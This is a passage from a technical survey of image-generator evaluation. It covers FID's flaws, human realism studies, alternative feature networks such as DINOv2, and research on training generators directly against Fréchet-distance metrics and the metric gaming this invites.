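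The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The two GANs have different generators as well as different discriminators, and Sauer and colleagues noted that FastGAN's generator produces unrealistic samples for some of its random inputs. That could explain why the faces were worse, but not why the FID did not reflect this. There is also some evidence that ImageNet features are not essential. When Sauer and colleagues compared two pretrained networks of the same design on images of churches, the one trained with CLIP's method gave an FID of 3.80 and the one trained on ImageNet gave 4.40. However, the best ImageNet network, a small EfficientNet, reached 1.65.

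The CLIP distance gave a different answer in the earlier study, where Sauer and colleagues computed it to rule out leakage. It favoured Projected GAN on faces, at 7.55 against 10.3 for StyleGAN2-ADA. The two findings can both be true, because Projected GAN's advantage was 27% by the CLIP distance and 58% by FID, as one would expect if leakage accounted for part of the gain. But people had preferred StyleGAN2-ADA, so the CLIP distance also ranked the two GANs wrongly in that comparison.

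### Later disputes about leakage

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) separately lists rival models that use pretrained discriminators, labelling them as having ImageNet feature leakage. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) objects to applying this label to StyleGAN-XL when it is trained on ImageNet, because the original finding concerned faces and other datasets. The objection is partly persuasive, since the classes are the subject of ImageNet pictures and matching them is part of the task. But a discriminator built on a classifier can still miss the same defects that FID misses.

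*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a CLIP distance alongside FID for D2O-F, a one-step generator, and concludes that its good scores do not come from leakage. Compared with SiD, an earlier method, D2O-F improved both distances on ImageNet (FID from 1.52 to 1.13, CLIP from 0.75 to 0.51) and on animal faces. On human faces, FID fell from 1.55 to 0.83 while the CLIP distance barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81. Resampling produced the same pattern, so the conclusion is doubtful for human faces. D2O-F did match SiD's CLIP distance with about 9 million training images instead of 500 million, which is an achievement however its FID is interpreted.

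### Where FID remains useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not recommend abandoning FID. They write that large values indicate failed training quite reliably, and that the score is highly dependable for following the progress of a training run. They add that when tuning a model's settings lowers FID, the results generally look better too, though their evidence for this is conversations with people who had together trained over 10,000 generative models, not a controlled test.

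FID is more trustworthy for comparing versions within one training setup, because the fringe features probably affect all their scores about equally. If a design reproduces seat belts slightly too rarely, this adds a similar amount to the score at every checkpoint, so the differences between checkpoints mostly reflect something else. With another architecture or another kind of discriminator, the added amount can change by several points. The comparison then mixes differences that people can see with differences that they can't, and the score doesn't show how much of each there is.

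Scores copied from other papers can also be misleading if they were computed with a different version of Inception-v3. The same StyleGAN2 faces had an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version, which has different weights.

Small differences in FID mean little, even within one setup. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred networks on ImageNet and found that repeating the training with a new random seed changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network. They recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting an error bar over several training runs. In some settings, FID also fails to track how good the images look. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* cites a case in which using more computation per image made the images visibly sharper but worsened FID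 on COCO. FID is therefore safer for tracking a training run than for choosing how a finished model should generate images.

For comparisons across architectures, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise confirming any gain with a Fréchet distance on features not trained on ImageNet, such as those of CLIP, SwAV or even an untrained network. Switching to another ImageNet classifier is not enough. *Are GANs Created Equal?* had reported that the choice of network barely affected rankings, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect this holds only among ImageNet classifiers. According to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), recent evaluations often replace Inception-v3 with CLIP or DINOv2, and researchers have since drawn the same kind of heatmap for these networks. It adds that features focused on an image's subject, including those of the replacements, may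 suppress the small irregularities that reveal that an image was generated.

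## Forty-one generators judged by people

Researchers who replace Inception-v3 with another feature network can check whether the new scores are better by comparing them with human judgments. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected such judgments for 41 generators. They paid 1,036 people to judge single images as real or generated, and gathered about 207,000 answers. The generators date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but researchers still use the answers to test metrics.

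### The real-or-fake test

Thirteen of the generators were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on the FFHQ faces and eight on the LSUN bedroom photographs. At least 25 people judged each generator, and each person judged only one. After 40 practice images, participants saw 200 more, one at a time, half from the generator and half from its training set. They knew the proportion, had unlimited time, and saw the correct answer after each judgment.

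The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that a participant misclassifies, averaged over participants. Someone who mistakes 10 photographs for generated images and 40 generated images for photographs has an error rate of 50/200, or 25%. A rate of 0% means people can always tell the generator's images from photographs, and 50% means they do no better than guessing.

The measure comes from *HYPE*, which admitted only people who had first correctly classified at least 65% of images from several GANs. Stein and colleagues gave participants practice instead, so that they could add new generators later without depending on the old ones. Feedback could have let participants improve during the test, but in pilot experiments the error rates in the first and second halves did not differ significantly.

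The error rate depends on both kinds of image, and people doubt real photographs more when the generated images are convincing. The real bedrooms always came from the same pool of 2,000 photographs, but people called them generated 13.0% of the time when the other images came from a weak generator and 33.4% of the time when they came from the best one.

### Diffusion models that FID underrated

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, diffusion models had significantly higher human error rates than every other type of generator. GANs came second on CIFAR-10, ahead of two older designs, an autoencoder and a normalizing flow. On ImageNet and bedrooms, GANs tied with transformer-based generators. On faces, GANs, diffusion models and transformers all tied, but this is weak evidence about diffusion models in general because the comparison included only one, against six GANs.

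The table lists some of the generators in order of FID within each collection. The FIDs come from the appendix of *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, and the last column gives the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features.

| Images | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate | Distance on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% | 79 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% | 215 |
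| ImageNet | GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% | 228 |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% | 112 |
| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% | 203 |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% | 99 |
| Bedrooms | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% | 548 |
| Bedrooms | ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% | 60 |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% | 636 |
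| Bedrooms | StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% | 240 |
| Bedrooms | iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% | 166 |
| Faces | StyleNAT | GAN | 2.11 | 29.9% | 229 |
| Faces | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.26 | 16.0% | 240 |
| Faces | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 25.5% | 436 |
| Faces | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% | 592 |
| Faces | StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 5.30 | 21.5% | 515 |
| Faces | LDM | Diffusion | 8.11 | 18.6% | 227 |

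On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than LDM, although LDM's images fooled people twice as often. On bedrooms, the generator with the best FID fooled people less often than all but one of the other seven. Some diffusion models did rank highly on FID. DiT-XL/2 had the best FID on ImageNet, and ADM had the second-best on bedrooms.

Some of the overrated GANs were trained with feedback from ImageNet-trained networks, which can lower FID without making images more realistic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original StyleGAN, whose discriminator was not pretrained, also had a better FID than the more convincing iDDPM.

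*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* reanalyzes these data and reports a correlation of +0.37 between FID and the error rate on ImageNet, where a good metric would have a negative correlation. The positive value comes almost entirely from the strongly guided DiT-XL/2. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.03. FID was therefore uninformative about realism on ImageNet, but it didn't systematically favour the less realistic generators.

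### Did the diffusion models lack variety?

The error rate measures only fidelity, whereas FID also responds to diversity. If the diffusion models produced convincing images with little variety, their worse FID scores would have been justified.

Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of n images, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n gives eigenvalues λ that add up to 1, and the score is

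exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If four images form two pairs of identical images, with no similarity between the pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the score is 2.

They applied the score to 100 images from each ImageNet category and averaged the results. With DINOv2 features, real photographs scored 15.93, DiT-XL/2 14.17 and its strongly guided version 5.61. Scoring all categories together was misleading. With Inception features, the guided version scored 129.92 and the photographs 88.57, which would make the guided version more varied. A score computed this way mostly reflects differences between categories, and the user chooses the category.

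GigaGAN had less natural variety than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than all but one of them. A lack of variety in the diffusion models therefore doesn't explain FID's ranking on ImageNet. The exception is the strongly guided DiT-XL/2, which has a poor FID because its images are repetitive, though realistic. The argument is weaker for bedrooms and faces because they have no categories and Stein and colleagues did not report the same comparison for them.

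### Were people rejecting unusual images?

People might also call an image fake because it shows something unusual. A generator that reproduced rarer kinds of photographs would then get an undeservedly low error rate.

To test this, Stein and colleagues compared the share of people who called each real photograph fake with the photograph's rarity score. About 13 people had judged each photograph. The rarity score is the radius of the smallest ball around a real image that contains the photograph, using the same balls that define precision. A large radius means that the photograph lies in a sparse region of feature space.

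On ImageNet and faces, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.01, whether the features came from Inception or DINOv2. On bedrooms it was about 0.1, which accounts for only 1% of the variation. This small correlation seems to come from some computer-rendered bedrooms in the LSUN collection, which are rare and, in a sense, correctly called fake. After Stein and colleagues removed the 6% of photographs that people most often called fake, the correlation was no longer significant. This is limited evidence, because removing images according to people's answers would weaken almost any correlation with those answers.

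The CIFAR-10 result is less clear. With Inception features the correlation was 0.28, and it was still 0.22 after the same removal. This hardly affects the case against FID, because CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where FID matched human judgments.

### Copies of training images

A generator that copied its training photographs would have a human error rate of 50%, because nobody could distinguish its output from the real images. It would also have a near-perfect Fréchet distance, so Stein and colleagues checked whether the best generators were copying.

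For each generated image, the study found the nearest training image by pixel differences. It then divided the distance between the two by the average distance between that training image and its own nearest neighbours. A very low ratio indicates a copy. The division corrects for photographs, such as those of plain skies, that are close to many others.

Most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced exact copies of training images, and the more powerful ones tended to copy more. On the other three collections, Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying. Some generated ImageNet and bedroom images closely recreated the content of a training photograph, but less than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images did. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the diffusion models' good scores on the larger collections, though the method could not detect images assembled from parts of several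 photographs.

Three automatic measures of memorization did much worse. One, AuthPct, counts a generated image as authentic unless it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other training image. In a test with points in a plane, fresh samples from the true distribution scored only 41%, although none was a copy. Negative values of another measure, the C_T score, are meant to indicate copying. The score was −25 for copied data, but it was also −16 for a generator that lacked variety and produced only the centres of five clusters.

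Stein and colleagues also replaced the training images with test images that had not been used to train the generators. Neither AuthPct nor the C_T score changed much, so both must have been measuring mainly something other than memorization. The pixel method is more reliable, but its threshold must be tuned by hand for each collection, and they advise against using it to rank generators.

### Nine feature networks

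Variety, rarity and copying had mostly been ruled out, which left Inception-v3 as a possible explanation. Stein and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance using features from nine networks and compared each version with the human error rates. Heatmaps of the kind introduced by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed roughly what influenced each distance.

Inception-v3 agreed poorly with people on every dataset except CIFAR-10. ConvNeXt, a larger and newer classifier, had similar heatmaps, usually concentrated on a single object, although its training data had many more categories. SwAV, which earlier work had proposed as a replacement, also agreed poorly with people. So did a small version of CLIP, but a larger CLIP trained on more data did much better. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, also did well, and its heatmaps were spread widely over texture and shape.

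Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2. The model was trained on 142 million images to predict the features of one view of an image from those of another. Its heatmaps usually covered both the main objects and the rest of the scene. With 20,000 images, the Fréchet distance computed from its features had the same relative error as FID, which uses Inception features, had with 50,000.

For any given network, the Fréchet distance and KID's kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically, so Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula and changed only the features. On ImageNet, held-out photographs had a distance of 21 and the best generator had a distance of 79, so the generators still had plenty of room to improve.

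### How well the recommendation has held up

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* compares several metrics against the same error rates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, and −1 would be perfect agreement.

| Metric | Bedrooms | Faces | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.11 | −0.59 | +0.37 | −0.96* |
| Fréchet distance on DINOv2 | −0.94* | −0.50 | −0.76* | −0.98* |
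| MMD on DINOv2 | −0.95* | −0.79* | −0.46 | −0.93* |
| CMMD | −0.98* | −0.20 | −0.67* | −0.96* |
| Saliency-accuracy score | −0.96* | −0.90* | −0.69* | −0.77* |

DINOv2 greatly improved the Fréchet distance on bedrooms and ImageNet but not on faces. With DINOv2, LDM's faces scored best of all nine generators, though people ranked them fourth, and StyleGAN2-ADA's scored second-worst, though people ranked them third. Projected GAN did get the worst score, which FID had failed to give it. FID's correlation on faces depends heavily on one very poor autoencoder and would be about −0.24 without it.

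CMMD did nearly as well as the DINOv2-based distance on three of the four collections, so these results don't show that DINOv2 is the only good choice. The saliency-accuracy score, which the same paper proposes, was significant on all four. It requires training a new classifier for each generator to tell that generator's images from real ones. The score combines the classifier's accuracy with the strength of its saliency maps, which show the pixels that influenced its decisions. Its designers compared several ways of summarizing the maps on these same generators and adopted one of the best, so the score may do less well on other generators.

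The same caution applies to DINOv2, because Stein and colleagues selected it from nine networks using these human data. Jia and colleagues provide a more independent test. On HPDv3, the DINOv2-based distance had a rank correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, higher than FID's 0.648. But the generator Infinity scored better than the real images on the DINOv2-based distance, at 160.3 against 171.0. On AGIQA, Jia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.657 for DINOv2, but their printed scores give only about 0.31, close to FID's 0.26. Both benchmarks record general preferences, which may differ from judgments of realism.

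DINOv2 can also separate generators with nearly equal FIDs, such as StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2. Using a larger DINOv2 network, Vashist and colleagues measured distances of 318 for StyleGAN-XL and 120 for DiT-XL/2, in line with the large difference in their human error rates. *GPIC* (2026), a benchmark built from a large collection of freely licensed images, uses the DINOv2-based distance as its main measure on the grounds that FID on ImageNet is saturated. Every generator it evaluated still scored worse than held-out photographs. The benchmark strongly discourages training on DINOv2 features and requires anyone who does so to disclose it, since a generator could otherwise be optimized for the metric itself.

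### Texture, sharpness and image tokens

Jia and colleagues argue that a better recognition network would not solve the problem. A network that recognizes dogs should assign the same label to a sharp photograph and a slightly blurred one, so training makes it insensitive to texture, sharpness and small local errors. People notice these things when they judge a generated image. Most networks then average their features over the whole image, which hides small defects further.

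SimCLRv2, one of the nine networks that Stein and colleagues tested, fits this argument well. It is trained to produce similar features for heavily altered versions of the same image. In the saliency-map paper, the Fréchet distance computed with SimCLRv2 had a correlation of +0.52 with the error rate on ImageNet, which is the wrong sign, and the correlations on the other collections were weak. DINOv2 is a partial counterexample, since it is also trained to match different views of an image, but the distances computed with it match people's judgments fairly well.

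Jia and colleagues support the argument with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. By this theorem, a network's features cannot contain more information about an image's quality than the image does. But this doesn't favour their alternative, because it applies equally to any other way of summarizing an image.

Their alternative uses a tokenizer, a network that, like VQGAN, can rebuild an image from codes. Rebuilding requires some information about appearance as well as content. The tokenizer, TiTok, turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their metric, the Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD), counts how often each code occurs in the real and generated sets and compares the two lists of frequencies, p and q:

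√(½ Σ(√p − √q)²)

The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the sets share no codes. For example, if two codes each made up 50% of the real set but 80% and 20% of the generated set, the result would be about 0.23. CHD averages this value with a second one, computed from pairs of neighbouring codes. The meaning of "neighbouring" is not obvious here, since TiTok produces a sequence and not a grid, but the second value changed the results only modestly.

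CHD rose steadily as Jia and colleagues added noise to images or shuffled blocks within them. It stabilized at about 1,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. Its rank correlation with human ratings on HPDv3 was 0.867, the highest of the set-based metrics they compared. For AGIQA they report 0.829, but the correlation calculated from the printed scores is about 0.54, which is still better than FID or the DINOv2-based distance.

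TiTok's training to reconstruct images does not fully explain these results. VQGAN, an older tokenizer that arranges its codes on a grid, also learns to reconstruct images. But when Jia and colleagues used its codes instead of TiTok's, the error in predicting human ratings on HPDv3 rose from 0.017 to 0.123, well above FID's 0.043.

They also trained a network to score single images from their codes, using artificially damaged photographs instead of human ratings. On pairs of images from HPDv3, the network picked the one people preferred 61.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the network is a weak substitute for human judgment.

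### One GAN at 24 stages of training

In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) studied a single generator during training, the setting where FID should work best. They trained CGS-GAN on a cleaned version of FFHQ and kept 24 snapshots, each with a lower FID than the one before, from 20.84 down to 4.68. Twenty participants each saw 720 photographs and 30 faces from every snapshot, for 350 milliseconds per image, and judged each image real or fake.

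People judged the faces real more often as FID fell. In a logistic regression, the odds of a "real" answer fell by about 27% with each additional point of FID. The exact figure may be unreliable because the analysis included the real photographs as images with an FID of 0. The analysis also allowed for differences between participants but not between snapshots, so the very small p-value overstates the strength of evidence from only 24 FID values. The overall trend is still clear, and participants also rejected faces from the worse snapshots faster.

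The raters' judgments varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was only 0.301. Raters agreed more about the snapshots with high FIDs. A study with two or three raters could easily have reached a different conclusion about the snapshots with low FIDs.

Nierula and colleagues then examined faces whose ratings did not match their snapshot's FID. FID seemed to miss unnatural skin texture, badly drawn glasses, and subtle errors around the eyes. Well-drawn glasses, by contrast, made faces from worse snapshots look more real. Inception's features may register that a face has glasses but not whether they are well drawn.

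This part of the study is suggestive at best, because even a snapshot with an excellent score can produce some bad faces without the score being wrong. A stronger test would compare two sets that differed only in how well the glasses were drawn. The clear trend with FID also doesn't hold between designs. InsGen and Projected GAN had the same FID on faces in the earlier study, but people misjudged 25.5% of images in one test and 12.0% in the other.

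### What "looks real" means in each test

Human tests of realism measure different things, so their results are not interchangeable. Stein and colleagues measured whether people who had practised, and could look as long as they liked, could tell a generator's images from its training photographs. Nierula and colleagues measured first impressions. *HYPE* includes a test of each kind. In its timed version, the display time shortens when people answer correctly and lengthens when they don't, and the score is the time they need to tell real images from generated ones. Two weak GANs both scored the minimum of 100 milliseconds, but the untimed version separated them clearly, with error rates of 10.0% and 3.8%.

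The selection of images also matters. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected about 750,000 judgments from 50,444 people for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. Accuracy depended on the display time, the complexity of the scene, the kinds of artifact and whether a person had selected the images. The team chose its 450 generated images from more than 3,000, leaving out those that looked generated at first glance, so its accuracy figures apply to images that someone trying to deceive might pick. Stein and colleagues used random samples instead.

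Some studies ask people whether an image is photorealistic. Kamali and colleagues avoided this question because it invites subjective answers. Stein and colleagues similarly object to a study whose participants had no practice and did not know the training set. These participants may call an image unrealistic because it is blurry, even if the real photographs are equally blurry.

In other tests, people see two images and choose the one that looks better, as in the comparison of finished and unfinished Muse images. This can reveal small differences, but it doesn't show whether either image would pass for a photograph. It also takes more work when there are many generators, since comparing 13 in pairs takes 78 comparisons, while a real-or-fake test takes 13 evaluations.

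Participants in the study of Projected GAN judged whole sheets of images. Stein and colleagues point out that one bad image can determine how people rate an entire sheet, but raters need to see a set of images to judge variety. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) makes the task more precise by naming one attribute. For pictures of animals, for example, raters might count the different backgrounds in each of two sets and then decide which set is more varied. Their answer covers only the named attribute, so a set with many backgrounds could still show the same animal in the same pose.

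A test with single images cannot detect a lack of variety. The strongly guided DiT-XL/2 had the highest error rate on ImageNet, although its images were far more repetitive than real photographs. Such a test also cannot detect copying, because copied photographs look real. Stein and colleagues add that realism to a human viewer may be the wrong goal when the images will train another network. They also leave open whether their approach works for medical or astronomical images, where an untrained viewer may not know what a real one looks like. The same difficulty arises with LiDAR scans.

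## Generators trained to minimise the Fréchet distance

Some image generators now get a better FID than real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, compared 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set with its training set and got an FID of 1.68. They scored 22 published generator configurations the same way, and 12 had a lower FID, the lowest being 1.01 for BAR-L. But when they showed people sheets of images from three generators next to sheets of validation photographs, people preferred the photographs to all three.

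A generator can get a better FID than real photographs without its images being as realistic. Part of the validation photographs' score of 1.68 is finite-sample bias. In the test by Vashist and colleagues, 50,000 random training photographs scored 0.85, and a perfect generator should score about the same. The rest presumably comes from small differences between the validation and training photographs. A generator fitted to the training set need not reproduce those differences. Matching a mean and a covariance is also much easier than producing realistic images, as Chen's noise images showed.

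Yang and colleagues then trained generators to lower the distance directly, a method they call FD-loss. This is a stronger intervention than choosing which images to score, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did, because it changes the generator itself. Earlier, *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) had added FID to the usual training objective of SNGAN, a GAN, which lowered its FID from 22 to 11. It also shows a BigGAN image in which this training restored a missing head, so a lower FID can accompany a better picture.

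### Why one batch is too small

A generator learns by gradient descent. The training program computes a number called the loss, works out how a small change to each weight would affect it, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Every step in computing FID allows this calculation, including the pass through Inception-v3. However, the program must keep the intermediate results for every image whose gradient it computes, which limits a batch to about 1,000 images, while FID normally needs 50,000.

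A batch of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 independent directions of Inception's 2,048-dimensional feature space. If FID's bias kept growing in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images, even 1,024 real photographs would score about 40. A good generator's true distance is only a few points, so a gradient based on the batch alone would mostly reflect chance.

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the generator's mean is 0.02 too high. The mean over a batch of 1,024 images has a standard error of about 0.031, so about a quarter of batches will have a mean below the real one, and the gradient will push the feature up when it should go down. With 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.0045, and the gradient has the wrong sign only a few times in a million.

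Yang and colleagues therefore used many images to estimate the distance but only a few to compute the gradient:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real training images once, and keep them fixed.
2. Take a generator that someone has already trained, generate 50,000 images and store the statistics of their features.
3. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images and compute their features.
4. Update the stored statistics with the new batch.
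5. Compute the Fréchet distance between the updated statistics and the real ones.
6. Calculate the gradient through the new batch only, treating the contribution of all earlier images as a constant. Adjust the generator's weights and return to step 3.

The earlier images help determine which way the features should move, and the new images connect the features to the generator's weights.

There are two ways to do the fourth step. A queue keeps the features of the most recent images, say the last 50,000, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. A running average needs less memory, since it stores only the mean μ and a table M with the average product of each pair of features. In its usual form, it is

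μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch

and the covariance is M − μμᵀ. The closer β is to 1, the more slowly old images fade.

Yang and colleagues tested both the queue and the running average on pMF-B, a small generator that produces an image in a single pass through its network and had an FID of 3.31 before this training. Training on the batch alone worsened the FID to 3.84. A queue of 5,000 images lowered it to 1.05 and a queue of 50,000 to 0.89, but a queue of 500,000 lowered it only to 1.22. The best running average, with β = 0.999, lowered it to 0.81.

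They attribute the longest queue's poor result to stale features, because its oldest images come from an earlier version of the generator. Staleness can't be the whole explanation. The average image in a queue of 500,000 is about 240 updates old, while the running average with β = 0.999, which gave the best score, has an average age of about 1,000 updates. The running average weights the newest batch most heavily and has no sudden cutoff, which may matter more than average age.

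### An FID of 0.72 in one step

The method worked on three families of generators. Two of them, pMF and iMF, already produced images in one step. The third, JiT, is a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps and up to 200 passes through its network. The largest model of each family started with an FID of 2.29 for pMF, 1.82 for iMF and 1.97 for JiT. After training on Inception features, all three reached an FID of 0.72 while generating images in one step.

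The change in JiT is the most impressive. A medium-sized version had an FID of 291.59 when Yang and colleagues made it produce an image in one step, so its output was useless. After they trained it to minimise the Fréchet distance, its FID was 0.77. Other methods of reducing the number of steps usually train the fast model to imitate a slow one or train it against a discriminator, but this method needed neither. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) has since extended the method to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, and also reports much lower FIDs.

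An FID of 0.72 is below the 0.85 of the random training photographs, so it is probably below what a perfect generator would get. A generator can score this low by making its images slightly too similar to one another, since a narrower distribution has smaller chance errors. The two scores come from different groups, whose programs may differ slightly, but in this range a lower FID is no longer evidence of better images.

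### Better images with a worse FID

The method does not require Inception-v3. Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B on the features of five networks, including SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions. The table also includes a copy trained on the features of three networks at once. The last column gives the Fréchet distance on CLIP features divided by the same distance for the validation photographs. This column is an independent check because no copy was trained on CLIP features.

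| Features used in training | FID | CLIP distance relative to validation photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 |

Among the copies trained on a single network, the order by FID is the exact reverse of the order by CLIP distance. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse, so anyone monitoring only FID would have stopped these runs as failures. Yang and colleagues found that all the copies generated better-looking images than the original, and that the three with FIDs from 4.89 to 7.71 generated objects with a more convincing structure than the one with an FID of 0.81.

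That judgement is based on sample sheets, because the later preference vote did not include these copies. The CLIP distances support it, but they may be biased towards the copy trained on SigLIP2 because CLIP and SigLIP2 were trained in similar ways. This explanation doesn't apply to DINOv2 or MAE, which did not learn from captions.

### FDr⁶

Since a single feature network can be so misleading, Yang and colleagues propose averaging over several. Raw Fréchet distances can't simply be averaged because their scales differ too much. The validation photographs score 56.87 with ConvNeXt-v2 and 0.04 with MAE. They therefore divide each distance by that of the validation photographs:

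FDr = distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training)

FDr⁶ is the mean of this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower is better. The Fréchet formula gives a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means that the generated images are only about 1.4 times as far from the training set as the validation photographs are. Yang and colleagues interpret it as twice as far.

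| Images | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| Drift-L | 1.43 | 10.51 |
| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 5.01 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained on Inception-v3 | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained on three networks | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-H, 50 steps | 1.97 | 7.66 |
| JiT-H, trained on Inception-v3, one step | 0.72 | 10.18 |
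| JiT-H, trained on three networks, one step | 0.75 | 2.65 |

Every generator in the table scores well above 1 on FDr⁶, including those with a lower FID than the photographs. FDr⁶ also distinguishes between generators with the same FID. When trained on Inception-v3, pMF-H and JiT-H both reached an FID of 0.72, but FDr⁶ improved for pMF-H and got worse for JiT-H. Going from 50 steps to one may explain some of JiT-H's worse score, but the version trained on three networks also took one step, and its FDr⁶ improved to 2.65.

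FDr⁶ depends much more on some networks than on others. For the original pMF-B, the ratio is 31.03 with SigLIP2 and 23.30 with CLIP but only 1.98 with Inception-v3. Its FDr⁶ is 13.70, of which SigLIP2 and CLIP together contribute two thirds and Inception-v3 about 2%. Replacing SigLIP2 or CLIP, which were trained on captions, could therefore change the scores considerably.

FDr⁶ also overstates the realism of images from generators trained on some of its six networks. Training pMF-B on SigLIP2 lowered FDr⁶ from 13.70 to 5.85, and more than half of that drop came from the SigLIP2 ratio. The version of JiT-H trained on three networks has ratios of 0.43 to 1.68 on those three, but 10.37 on CLIP.

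Yang and colleagues describe the measure as more robust than FID alone but no substitute for human evaluation. They note that it depends on the choice of networks and still compares only means and covariances, and they believe that some visible flaws are not detected by any of the networks they tested.

### Goodhart's law

Yang and colleagues stress-tested pMF-B to see how far training could push the scores. They raised the learning rate to 100 times its normal value and optimised Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, for which higher is better. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for the validation photographs. Its FID of 2.09 was also better than the original model's 3.31. But its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66. Other early runs also produced poor images, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1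 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900.

Yang and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure used as a target stops measuring what it was meant to. When training doesn't involve FID, a generator usually lowers it by producing images that are more like the training data overall. If training rewards a lower FID, the generator can also lower it through changes that don't improve the images.

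Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this "Fréchet hacking". To demonstrate it, they kept the generator pMF-B fixed and learned one noise pattern to add to its output, choosing it only to minimise FID. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They also followed JiT-B, the smallest JiT model, as it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates, its Inception distance fell by 29.4% while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. Stopping early can therefore limit the damage if someone monitors a feature network that training does not use.

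The opposite kind of manipulation lowers FID without visibly changing the images. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 4,096 copies of one picture. They placed two target vectors along each of the 2,048 principal axes of the real feature cloud, at equal distances on either side of the mean. With suitable weights, these targets have exactly the same mean and covariance as the real features. They then altered the pixels of each copy to bring its features closer to one of the targets. FID fell to 11.2% of its initial value, although every image still looked like the original picture.

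Berthet and colleagues propose replacing the Fréchet formula with a sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance projects all the feature vectors onto a random line, sorts the real and generated values separately, and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank, then averages the results over many lines. Since it compares the whole distribution along each line, matching the mean and covariance is not enough to bring it to zero. In their test, the distance fell to 31.1% of its initial value, compared with 12.2% for MMD. It was harder to fool than FID, but the score for a set of near-identical pictures should not have improved at all, and the attack was not designed against this distance.

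### The preference vote

Yang and colleagues trained their best models on three of the six networks used in FDr⁶, so a good FDr⁶, like a good FID, could result from training to minimise the metric rather than from greater realism. They acknowledge that they might only have found a broader metric that training can still exploit, and they ran a preference vote to check.

Each voter saw two sheets of nine images from the same ImageNet category and chose the sheet with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Voters did not know where the images came from. A tie counted as half a win for each side. Some votes compared a generator trained on the three networks with its original version, starting from the same random noise. The others compared a generator with validation photographs. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

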